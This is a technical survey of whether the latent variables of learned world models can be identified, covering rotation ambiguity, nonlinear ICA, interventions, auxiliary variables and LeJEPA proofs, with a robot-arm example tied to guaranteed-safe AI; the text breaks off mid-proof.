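# Building identifiable latent variables into world models versus auditing them after training

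## World models, their latent variables and why prediction does not fix their meaning

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. Experts write some world models, such as epidemiologists' outbreak simulators, by hand. Recent ones in robotics and driving are mostly neural networks that learn to predict from video and sensor recordings.

A learned world model makes predictions using internal variables, or latents, that nobody has labeled. One latent might track the position of a cup on a table, or it might track a mixture of the cup's position, the lighting and the location of someone walking past. The model could predict equally well either way. This hardly matters if the model only has to play a video game, but it is important to an engineer who wants to correct the model, monitor one quantity in it, or prove that a robot using it will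 keep away from people. The engineer can choose training data and model structure that tie the latents to variables in the world, or train the model without these constraints and find out afterwards what its latents represent.

### A robot arm, a cup and a person

A camera might film a robot arm moving a cup across a table while a person works on the other side. The state of the scene at any moment is the positions and speeds of the gripper, the cup and the person, along with the brightness of the room. These numbers form a list z, and they are the true latents. The camera records only an image x = g(z), where g is a complicated function describing how light and lenses turn the state into the image.

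A world model for this scene has an encoder f, which turns an image x into a list of learned latents, ẑ = f(x). It also has a transition function T, which predicts the next ẑ from the current ẑ and a motor command. Many world models add a decoder that turns latents back into an image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder and learn to predict the representation of the next image rather than its pixels. To plan, the robot's software runs T forward under many candidate sequences of commands and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome.

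The composite map h = f∘g, which runs from state to image to learned latents, links the world's latents to the model's. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) builds its analysis around this map. Outside a simulation, nobody can inspect h directly because nobody can observe the state z.

Good prediction barely constrains h. Suppose a model with a decoder predicts the camera's images perfectly, and let φ be any invertible function on its latents ẑ. We can build a second model that applies φ after the encoder, φ⁻¹ before the transition function and φ after it, and φ⁻¹ before the decoder. Each φ⁻¹ cancels the φ before it, so both models output the same images for the same commands. But the second model's latents are φ(ẑ). If ẑ has one entry for the cup and one for the person, φ(ẑ) may have no entry for either.

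A perfect prediction score is therefore no evidence against scrambling. Training may still leave the latents unscrambled, because networks have limited size and training may well favor some versions of the latents over others.

### Identifiability

The missing property is called identifiability. Under the classical definition, given in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. The paper uses a simulated coin as a counterexample. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 1 gives the same coin as μ = 2 with σ = 2. No estimation method can tell these settings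 apart, however many flips it uses, because the model gives both the same distribution of flips.

Latents are identifiable if every model that fits the training criterion equally well has the same latents, up to a stated ambiguity. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) express this ambiguity as a class of transformations G, and an encoder identifies the latents up to G if h belongs to G. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee.

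Identifiability depends on both the data and the training criterion, so it makes no sense to call an architecture identifiable without naming the data it will learn from. Klindt and colleagues call identifiability "a joint statement" about the world and the learner. In the table scene, if the person stands still in every recording, no criterion can recover the person's position as a variable. If the person moves about but the criterion scores only the part of the image around the cup, training does not require any latent to represent the person.

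An identifiability theorem starts from a list of "true latents", and someone also has to decide which quantities belong on that list. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit with measurable temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model with latents for temperature and current captures everything, as does a model with latents for all four. Similarly, in the robot's scene, the distance from gripper to person is a function of their two positions, but it is just as real as they are.

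### Four grades of recovery

The table lists the ambiguities that matter for world models, from weak recovery at the top to strong recovery at the bottom.

| Remaining ambiguity | Learned latents, given true latents z | What holds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible distortion | ẑ = h(z), with h invertible | All the information is present, in an unknown code |
| Linear map | ẑ = Az, with A an invertible matrix | A weighted sum of learned latents gives back each true one |
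| Rotation or reflection | ẑ = Qz, with Q an orthogonal matrix | Distances between states also survive |
| Signed permutation | Each ẑᵢ is one true latent, perhaps with its sign flipped | Each learned latent has a meaning of its own |

Linear identifiability already helps a lot, because a probe (a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the frozen latents) can then be a weighted sum. But each learned latent may still mix every variable in the scene. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent blends the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it to correct the cup's position also changes the knife's. Only component-wise identifiability, the bottom row of the table, rules this out.

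Researchers also use a grade that sits beside the ladder, in which each learned latent depends on exactly one true latent but possibly on a warped scale, such as the cube of the person's position. This separates the variables but loses their units, so "at least half a meter" means nothing until somebody calibrates the scale. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that nobody can estimate a treatment's average effect from a latent version of the treatment on an unknown nonlinear scale without additional information. The paper also shows that some uses need less than full separation. An analyst adjusting for a group of confounding variables can leave them mixed with one another, as long as the mixture is invertible. How far down the ladder a world model has to go therefore depends on the questions it will be used to answer.

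### Two Gaussians and a 45-degree turn

The gap between a rotation and a signed permutation is the hardest one in the table to close, although it looks small. Two variables are enough to see why.

Let z₁ be the cup's position along the table and z₂ the person's. Measure each from its average and scale it to variance one, and suppose that the two are independent standard Gaussians. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

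u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Both new variables have mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the average of (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ + z₂) = z₁² − z₂², which is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Linear combinations of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians, as z₁ and z₂ were.

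The same result follows more quickly from the density. For the original pair, the density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The new variables satisfy u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the rotation does not change that distance.

But each new variable depends equally on the cup and the person. Solving for the original variables gives z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2. Raising u₁ by one unit while holding u₂ fixed therefore moves the cup 0.71 units one way and the person 0.71 units the other way. An encoder that outputs u₁ and u₂ loses no information, and its latents have the same distribution as the true ones, so no test on that distribution can distinguish it from an encoder that outputs z₁ and z₂.

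Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a Gaussian model of n variables supplies only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to solve for the n² unknown entries of a mixing matrix. The classical solution, which they also describe, is to assume that the latents are not Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ were uniform, their joint values would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond, so the rotation would be detectable. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this change in shape. It works when the observations are a linear mixture of the latents, which camera images are not.

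### Why independence is not enough

Independence alone does not identify latent variables that are mixed nonlinearly. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that, without limits on the mixing function, data can always be written in terms of independent components in infinitely many ways, and that these solutions differ by more than trivial changes of order or scale.

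A construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952 shows that independence alone does not identify latent variables. Suppose two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, both depend on cup and person. At each moment, x₂ can be replaced by its percentile among all the occasions on which x₁ had its present value. Whatever x₁ is, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the percentile is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the percentile carry all the information in the two readings. They therefore qualify as a pair of independent components, although x₁ is a raw sensor reading that still mixes cup and person. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly calls this absurd, because any observed variable could pass for a component if independence were the only test. Starting from other functions of x₁ and x₂ gives infinitely many more pairs.

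Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, sharpened the result for modern representation learning. Take two or more independent latents with any density. Their theorem provides infinitely many invertible maps that leave the joint distribution of the latents unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. The proof is the 45-degree turn in disguise:

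1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using any orthogonal matrix without a zero entry.
4. Undo the second step, then the first.

Uniform latents, like Gaussian ones, can be thoroughly mixed without changing their distribution. A nonlinear map can transform them into Gaussian latents, rotate those, and transform the result back into uniform latents.

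Any set of observations from such a world therefore has two explanations, one with latents z and one with the mixed latents. A representation that separates the latents in one explanation must entangle those in the other, and a learner that has only the observations cannot tell which explanation is correct. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

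These results are strong, but they depend on strong assumptions. The 1999 theorem allows any smooth invertible mixing. The same paper shows that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles and meets some further conditions. Locatello and colleagues prove their theorem for independent latents, although they expect it to extend to dependent ones. Their theorem also concerns arbitrary worlds, and they note that the actual world may have structure that a well-chosen learner could exploit.

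Locatello and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds that structure on its own, using more than 12,000 models that covered six methods and seven sets of fairly simple images. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true latents. Adding the strength of the regularization brought this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. These are old methods on toy images, so the numbers may not apply to present-day world models, but they are evidence against expecting ordinary training to separate the latents by itself.

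Both theorems assume that the data are separate snapshots in no particular order, whereas a world model learns from sequences, usually with a record of the actions. Hyvärinen's *Publications*, the annotated list on his website, summarizes the 1999 paper as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure. The main ways around the impossibility use time, actions and interventions.

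Observing how the variables change over time does not always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the cup and the person move from one frame to the next by the rule that Klindt and colleagues use, in which each new position is ρ times the old one plus √(1 − ρ²) times fresh Gaussian noise. If both share the same ρ, then u₁ and u₂ follow the same rule, because the rotated noise is also standard Gaussian. With ρ = 0.9, the mean squared change per step is 0.4 for both the true pair and the mixed pair, so a JEPA that learns by keeping successive representations close together would score them identically. If instead the cup had ρ = 0.9 and the person ρ = 0.5, the next value of u₁ would depend on the present u₂ with a weight of 0.2, and the mixing would be detectable in the data.

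### Scoring recovery with the mean correlation coefficient

When researchers test an identifiable method, they usually build a simulated world so that they know the true latents z and can compare them with the learned latents ẑ. Their usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. Researchers correlate every learned latent with every true one and take the absolute values. They then pair the latents one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. A score of 1 means the method recovered the true latents up to order, sign and scale.

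In the rotated pair, u₁ and u₂ each correlate with both z₁ and z₂ at 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71 even though each new variable is an even blend of z₁ and z₂. With four latents, a rotation can spread each one evenly over all four learned latents, which lowers the MCC to 0.5. In both cases a linear probe would still recover every true latent perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance that the probe explains) of 1. A high R² with a middling MCC therefore indicates that the latents are all present but still mixed, which is why papers often report both scores. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, uses MCC where the theory guarantees recovery of individual latents and R² where it guarantees only the right subspace.

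MCC can also make a model look better than it is. If the learned latents are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, and the true latents are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If the person tends to stand near the cup, so that z₁ and z₂ correlate at 0.9, the same encoder scores 0.99. Joshi and colleagues found scores of up to 0.97 for entangled encoders when the true latents were correlated. They also showed that random codes, unrelated to the world, score roughly √(2 log m / n) for m learned latents and n samples, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 latents and 100 samples.

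Outside simulations, z is not available for comparison, so researchers sometimes compute the MCC between two copies of a model trained from different random seeds. This measures whether training is repeatable, but both copies can learn the same wrong mixture.

### Two strategies, and what a safety proof would need from them

In identifiable training, the developer picks data and a training criterion for which a theorem restricts h to one of the smaller classes on the ladder. The guarantee is only as good as the match between the theorem's assumptions and the real scene. A post-hoc audit starts from a model trained for prediction alone. The auditor freezes the weights and looks for meaning in the latents, for example with probes, or with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An audit needs no theorem about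 the world, but its findings depend on the cases the auditor examined. Klindt and colleagues observe that a linear probe in effect tests whether the model has recovered the true latents up to a linear map, so the two strategies overlap.

This difference matters for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define this as a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model. For the robot, the specification might require the gripper to stay at least half a meter from the person. That condition, a safety predicate, has to refer to something in the model, so they ask for a world model detailed enough to express it. In a model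 with the latents u₁ and u₂, the person's position is (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and a verifier can use that formula only if somebody has established it. A verifier that treated u₂ as the person's position could return a valid proof about a quantity that combines the positions of the person and the cup equally. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes the same gap in terms of safety engineering, noting that current world models predict well but often leave out operational assumptions and safety constraints. A full guarantee needs several further links between the latents and the world, but the specification cannot refer to anything in the model unless the meanings of the latents are known.

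## What data and structure can fix the latents during training

The rotated latents u₁ and u₂ pass every statistical test on a single set of passive snapshots. They can fail once the data or the model includes more, such as a deliberate change to one variable, a record of changing conditions, a pattern over time, or a limit on how many pixels each latent affects. Identifiability theorems exist for all of these, but their requirements differ greatly, and some are much easier to meet for a robot's arm than for a person standing next to the robot.

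### Changing one variable at a time

An intervention deliberately changes the mechanism that sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose an experimenter spreads the cup's positions more widely, raising the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4, without affecting the person. In the true coordinates, only the variance of z₁ changes. In the rotated coordinates, both variances become (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the covariance rises from 0 to (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

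A model with the rotated latents therefore has to represent the experiment as a change to both variables. Adding a causal arrow from u₁ to u₂ does not avoid this. If only the mechanism for u₂ had changed, u₁ would still have variance 1. If only the mechanism for u₁ had changed, u₂ would still have variance 1, because it did not depend on u₁ before the experiment. A training criterion that allows only one mechanism to change per dataset rules out the rotated model.

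The same calculation works for any angle. If the learned latents are Qz for some rotation or reflection Q, their covariance after the intervention is the identity matrix plus 3qqᵀ, where q is the first column of Q. This is a change to a single variable only if q has one nonzero entry, which means one learned latent equals z₁ up to sign. With two latents, the other must then equal z₂ up to sign. With three, a rotation could still mix z₂ and z₃, and separating them takes another intervention.

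Camera images mix the latents nonlinearly, so covariances are not enough for a proof. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) compare the probability density of the same image in two datasets. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio. In the cup example the ratio is ½exp(3z₁²/8), which depends only on the cup's position. If a candidate model represents the change between datasets as a change in its own latent ẑ₁, it must produce the same ratio from ẑ₁ alone. Moving ẑ₂ while holding ẑ₁ fixed then changes neither the ratio nor z₁, so z₁ depends only on ẑ₁. The rotated coordinates fail this requirement because their exponent is 3(u₁ + u₂)²/16, which depends on both variables.

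This argument works only if the ratio varies with z₁ almost everywhere, a condition called interventional discrepancy. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample for when the condition fails, using two independent latents whose densities are flat over the same square in every dataset. Inside that square, rotating each point around the center by an angle that depends on its distance from the center mixes the latents but leaves every distribution unchanged. An intervention that changes a latent's distribution over only a small part of its range is therefore not enough.

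### Perfect and soft interventions

The variables in a scene usually influence one another. Suppose the person tends to follow the cup, so that z₂ = 0.8z₁ + e, where e is noise independent of z₁. A perfect (or hard) intervention removes the cup's influence on the person. The experimenter might send the person to randomly chosen positions, regardless of where the cup is. A soft intervention changes the person's behavior but leaves some of the cup's influence in place. For example, asking the person to fidget more raises only the variance of e.

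Fidgeting is not enough to identify the person's position, z₂. Let e = z₂ − 0.8z₁ be the person's deviation from where the cup's position would place them. A model with latents z₁ and e fits the passive recordings, the intervention on the cup and the fidgeting as well as a model with z₁ and z₂ does, and each experiment changes only one mechanism in either model. But e is no use for enforcing a half-meter distance. The random list rules out the model with e. Once the person follows the list, z₂ is independent of z₁, so e depends on z₁. A perfect intervention on e could not create that dependence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the general form of this construction to explain why soft interventions do not usually suffice.

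Liang and colleagues work out how much ambiguity soft interventions leave when the developer already knows the causal graph (which variables influence which) and the target of each intervention. In a chain where z₁ influences z₂ and z₂ influences z₃, with one soft intervention per variable, the second learned latent can mix z₁ with z₂, and the third can mix all three. If the single soft intervention on z₃ is replaced with six sufficiently varied ones, the third latent no longer includes z₁ but can still mix z₂ with z₃. One perfect intervention per variable separates all three.

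### How many interventions the theorems require

To identify 20 latents with a known graph and known intervention targets, Liang and colleagues require 20 perfect interventions and a passive recording. They also prove that 19 interventions are too few if the latent without one has a cause among the others. If all 20 latents are independent, 19 interventions are enough but 18 are not.

Developers seldom know the graph in advance and may not know what each intervention changed. For two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a passive recording and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to identify the latents, even when the graph and the intervention targets are unknown. Without target labels, a model might attribute the cup experiment to its person latent and the person experiment to its cup latent. They rule out this swap by assuming that the interventions are not fine-tuned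 to the passive distribution, which they argue should hold for randomly chosen mechanisms. They trained generative models on 50 simulated two-latent worlds, and only the models with the correct graph and targets reached MCCs close to 1. In most cases the correct model also fitted held-out data best, so comparing fits can help to find the targets.

For more than two latents, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each one. The developer must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same latent, but doesn't need to know which latent it is. A model with 20 latents therefore needs 40 datasets, none of them passively recorded.

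Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, don't need to know which two interventions target the same latent. They use two perfect interventions per latent and a passive recording, or 41 datasets in all, and they restrict neither the mixing nor the causal model beyond smoothness and invertibility. Their algorithm uses score functions (gradients of the log density). When two datasets come from different perfect interventions on the same variable, the difference between their scores has a single nonzero entry in the true coordinates, which the algorithm uses to find the right encoder.

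The number of interventions needed is partly due to the generality of the result. In Varıcı and colleagues' comparison of earlier theorems, one perfect intervention per latent is enough if the mixing is linear, or if the causal relations are linear with Gaussian noise. One of those theorems needs only soft interventions when the mixing is polynomial. It is also unclear whether the general case needs two per latent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues approximately recovered three simulated latents from one intervention each when they supplied the causal order, so better proofs may lower the figure of 40.

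### Environments and auxiliary variables

A developer who cannot isolate one variable may still have recordings from many conditions. An auxiliary variable labels these conditions, for example by site or time of day. The condition can change all the latents at once, and the developer does not need to know how. However, the latents must be independent of one another within each condition.

The rotation example shows what kind of alteration helps. Suppose a new setting moves the cup's average position by one unit. The averages of u₁ and u₂ each move by 0.71, but the two remain independent Gaussians, so the rotated model still fits. If the setting raises the cup's variance to 4 instead, the covariance of 1.5 appears and the rotated model breaks the independence condition. If it raises both variances to 4, u₁ and u₂ are independent again. The settings have to change the spread of the two latents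 by different factors. (As an intervention, the shift in the cup's average would have been informative, because an interventional theorem allows only one latent to change.)

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) turns this idea into a theorem. Let k be the number of statistics that describe each latent's distribution within a setting. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both vary, k is 2. With n latents, the theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different settings, so 20 latents require 21 settings if k = 1 and 41 if k = 2. The count comes from the log density ratios between each new setting and the first. Each ratio is a weighted sum of the nk statistics plus a constant, so nk independent ratios determine the statistics up to a linear map. Further conditions reduce that map to a reordering. If only the means of Gaussian latents vary, k is 1, but the ambiguity up to rotation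 remains even with the required number of settings.

Most of the 41 settings are needed to undo the nonlinear mixing. The Gaussian proofs for JEPAs show that the latents are recovered up to a rotation. If only that rotation remained, two settings could be enough for 20 latents, provided that each latent's variance changed by a different factor between them.

Liang and colleagues compare this route with their own for independent latents. The condition in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* amounts to 2n interventions that each act on every latent, plus a passive recording, which is also 41 datasets for 20 latents. Liang and colleagues' route uses single-target interventions and needs 20 datasets, including the passive one.

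None of these totals is a sample count. *I Don't Need u* (2021) says the guarantee for identifiable variational autoencoders assumes infinite data, a generative network flexible enough to fit any function, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and training that reaches the global optimum.

### Dependence over time

Time can replace hand-made labels. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) relies on the statistics of real signals changing over time. The method cuts a recording into segments and trains a classifier to tell which segment each observation came from. If the cup moves a lot in the morning and the person in the afternoon, the classifier succeeds by representing those differences, and the paper's theorem shows that independent latents can be recovered from its hidden layer.

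A recording whose statistics never drift can still help fix the latents, because successive frames depend on one another. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* stresses that neither drift nor dependence over time implies the other. It describes permutation-contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real successive observations from randomly paired ones. This method can separate latents with identical distributions if their dependence over time is, loosely speaking, non-Gaussian enough.

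The cup and the person fail that test when they have Gaussian steps and the same ρ, as the previous section showed. Suppose instead that each stays still most of the time and occasionally moves abruptly, usually at different moments. A typical movement then changes one true latent but both rotated ones, so we can distinguish the two descriptions from the data. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) gives sufficient conditions on the strength and non-Gaussian form of the dependence, and its framework handles drift, autocorrelation and noisy observations together. These methods need no interventions, but they assume that the latents evolve independently, which fails when the person reacts to the robot.

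Recorded actions can greatly reduce the number of interventions needed. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes BISCUIT, a method by Lippe and colleagues for videos of an agent interacting with a scene. At each step the agent either does or does not interact with a given variable, and the model infers which from the action and the previous frame. Each variable needs its own pattern of interactions across the actions, and the minimum number of actions is ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2, or 6 for 20 latents. The minimum grows logarithmically because each added action doubles the number of possible yes/no patterns, so five actions already allow 32. Two variables that the agent cannot influence, such as the person's position and the brightness of the room, do not meet the requirement because the agent never interacts with either, which gives them the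 same pattern.

Data in which the agent takes no action can also help identify the latents. *IADD-TR* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, uses these zero-action data to identify the observable part of the state that an action brings about, wherever the data cover the relevant states. If states and actions vary enough, the hidden part can then be identified component by component, with no further zero-action data.

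### Sparse dependence

Some theorems restrict the structure of the world instead of requiring richer data. At any moment, a small movement of the cup changes the pixels around it, and a small movement of the person changes other pixels. If 1,000 pixels respond to the cup and 5,000 to the person, there are 6,000 links between the true latents and the pixels. In the rotated model, changing either u₁ or u₂ moves both objects, so each latent is linked to all 6,000 pixels, for a total of 12,000 links. A training penalty on the number of links therefore favors the true latents, even with passive snapshots. Zheng and colleagues treat sparse links between latents and observations as a separate source of identifiability, and note that every route to identifiability relies on structure that the representation objective doesn't provide.

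Sparsity can separate variables only if they affect different sets of pixels. The cup's left-right and front-back positions affect the same pixels, so blending them adds no links. Sparsity can fail even when the sets differ. Because room brightness already affects every pixel, a learned cup latent can absorb some of the brightness without changing the number of links.

Sparsity can also apply to the dynamics. *World Action Verifier* (2026) builds on a result by Lachapelle for worlds in which each latent's next value depends on only a few current latents and actions. For instance, the cup's next position depends on the cup and the gripper but not on the lamp. If the dependency graph is sparse in the right way and the mapping from latents to observations is invertible, the result implies that every latent can be recovered, up to the order of the latents and a separate change of scale for each.

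### Recovering a group instead of every latent

Several results from 2026 relax these requirements, two of them by recovering a group of latents together. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists six assumptions that earlier interventional theorems tend to combine. The first four are that each intervention targets one variable, cuts it off from its causes, comes with a matched partner, and changes the distribution almost everywhere. The other two are that the samples are independent and that the developer knows the number of latents.

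Their theorem replaces the first four. The interventions may be soft and may change several unknown variables at once. The theorem recovers the block of all variables changed by any intervention, as an invertible function of the true block that doesn't depend on variables outside it. It needs a passive recording and at least as many sufficiently varied interventions as the block has variables, so a block of 5 among 20 latents needs at least 5 interventions.

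The block must also contain the direct causes of all its members, because the density ratio for a soft intervention depends on both the target and its causes. A cause outside the block would therefore enter the ratio too. For example, a block containing the gripper and the cup would violate this condition if the robot slows down whenever the person comes near, because the person's position would then be a cause of the gripper's position.

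Acartürk and colleagues also tested the method on images of a simulated robot, where successive frames were dependent and the number of latents was uncertain. The learned block still kept significant information about the robot's pose, but it may mix its variables in any invertible way. If a specification refers to one of those variables, a later step has to separate it from the others.

*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the latents relevant to a task without using interventions or dependence over time. It penalizes the model for using more latents than a task needs. The paper proves that without the penalty, the model uses at least as many latents for each task as are relevant, and may mix in irrelevant ones. With the penalty, the latents assigned to a task are an invertible function of the relevant latents alone. In simulations where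 a fifth of the latents were relevant, the latents learned for a task predicted the relevant ones well and the others poorly. On generated pictures of cats, the penalty kept edits for glasses, hats and ties from also changing the color.

The paper describes this as needing no additional information, which is slightly overstated. Its theory treats the tasks as observed variables, so someone has to label or infer them. The tasks partly serve the purpose that an auxiliary variable serves in other methods.

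In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) also aim to separate every latent, but without labels for the environments. Their model receives a few example sequences from the same environment and infers its parameters, such as the length of a pendulum. Their theorem shows that the state, the environment's parameters and the transition function can be recovered together, up to reordering and separate changes of scale. It still requires 2m + 1 sufficiently different environments for m state latents, or 41 environments for 20 latents.

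Recovering the environment mattered for prediction. On a simulated pendulum, Ye and colleagues report MCCs of 1.00 for the state and 0.98 for the environment. A competing method that used environment labels scored 0.98 for the state when it was given the whole sequence, but only 0.04 for the environment. When it had to forecast, its state score fell to 0.78. A world model can therefore encode the current state accurately and still predict later states less accurately.

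The totals for 20 latents are as follows.

| Result | What the developer needs | Total for 20 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, independent latents | Known targets, one per intervention | 19 interventions and a passive recording |
| Liang and colleagues, dependent latents | Known graph and targets, perfect interventions | 20 interventions and a passive recording |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Perfect interventions in known pairs, targets unknown | 40 interventions |
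| Varıcı and colleagues | Perfect interventions, pairs and targets unknown | 40 interventions and a passive recording |
| *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, k = 2 | An auxiliary variable that makes the latents independent | 41 settings |
| Ye and colleagues | Example sequences from each environment | 41 environments |
| BISCUIT | Recorded actions, a distinct pattern for each latent | 6 actions |
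| Acartürk and colleagues, block of 5 | Soft interventions on unknown targets | At least 5 interventions and a passive recording; recovers only the block |

### What a simulator, a robot and a log can supply

A simulator can supply everything in the table. Its programmer can set any variable, cut any influence and record the target of every intervention. The programmer can also replay a scene with the same random numbers and one variable changed, which gives matched before-and-after pairs that von Kügelgen and colleagues regard as harder to obtain than separate interventional datasets. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) demonstrates learning from such pairs on a simulated robot arm that touches a circuit of lights. The method recovered the variables and the causal graph when the lights had continuous brightness, but had difficulty when they were only on or off. Contact,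 grasping and whether a door is open are also discrete, and most of the theorems above assume continuous latents. A simulator also already contains the true latents, so a developer could train on them directly, and identifiability theorems are most valuable where that is impossible.

A physical robot can intervene well on itself because its software chooses the commands, so it can randomize the gripper's position and log the target. Klindt and colleagues also describe actions as interventions on the latents. Intervening on the cup is harder because the robot usually moves it by moving the gripper, which changes both. Intervening on the person is hardest. An experimenter can ask a volunteer to stand on randomly chosen marks, which is close to a perfect intervention, but nobody can do this with passers-by. If the robot randomizes everything except a person who reacts to it, the lower bound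 from Liang and colleagues applies because the untouched variable has a cause. Interventions on the other 19 variables then do not identify all the latents. Temporal or sparse structure would have to supply the missing information about the person, the variable that matters most to safety.

A logged dataset contains no interventions unless somebody planned them. Different sites, seasons and operators can serve as auxiliary settings, but these changes are mostly soft, affect several variables and have unknown targets. Site labels from 41 sites do not automatically satisfy the theorem, which requires the cup and the person to be independent within each site.

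Even recorded commands may carry little information if the state determines them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear Gaussian world observed through an unknown invertible function. The next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state and a is the command. If the logged policy always chose a = Kz, the log can then be used to estimate only the combined effect (A + BK)z, and no method can tell what a different command would have done. The paper's theorem therefore requires the commands to vary in every direction even when the state is the same. With this variation and a condition on how predictable the latents are, both the state and its response to commands can be recovered up to a rotation. If the variation is weak, a model with a small training error can have a large error on commands that the policy rarely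 chose. The error can grow by up to a factor inversely proportional to the variance of the commands in the direction where they vary least. A developer who controls the recording can easily create the required variation by adding random noise to the commands, but nobody can add it to an existing log.

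## Identifiability proofs for predictive world models

The theorems so far concern methods designed to identify latents, but Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA in *LeJEPA* (2025) as a simple and stable way to train encoders without labels. They tested it on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Klindt and colleagues later proved that the same method recovers the world's latents up to a rotation if the latents are Gaussian and change over time in a particular way. When those conditions hold, developers get this guarantee from a training method already in use.

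### LeJEPA's two objectives

LeJEPA learns from pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames. Its alignment objective penalizes the squared distance between the representations of the two frames. On its own, this objective has a useless solution, because an encoder can make the distance zero by mapping every image to the same point.

The other objective, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), rules out that solution. It projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and penalizes any projection whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian. If every projection is a standard Gaussian, the learned latents are independent standard Gaussians. Balestriero and LeCun chose this distribution because they had proved it minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks.

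SIGReg does not identify the latents without alignment. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral, the distance-dependent rotation from the previous section. The spiral leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, so an encoder that output the spiraled coordinates would satisfy SIGReg perfectly. Only alignment rules out this encoder, because the spiral moves the two members of a typical pair further apart.

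### Why the best encoder is a rotation

The theorem assumes N independent standard Gaussian latents and an encoder with exactly N outputs. Each latent follows the rule from the opening section, in which the new value is ρ times the old one plus √(1 − ρ²) times fresh Gaussian noise, with the same ρ for every latent. The observation must also contain the whole state. A single frame shows the person's position but not their speed, so the encoder needs several frames at once if the latents include speeds.

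Let z be the present state, z′ the next one and h the map from true to learned latents. SIGReg gives every learned latent a variance of one, so multiplying out the alignment loss gives

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)].

Minimizing the loss therefore means maximizing the correlation between each learned latent and its own next value. The rest of the proof establishes how high that correlation can be.

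1. **A true latent has correlation ρ with its next value.** This follows directly from the rule.

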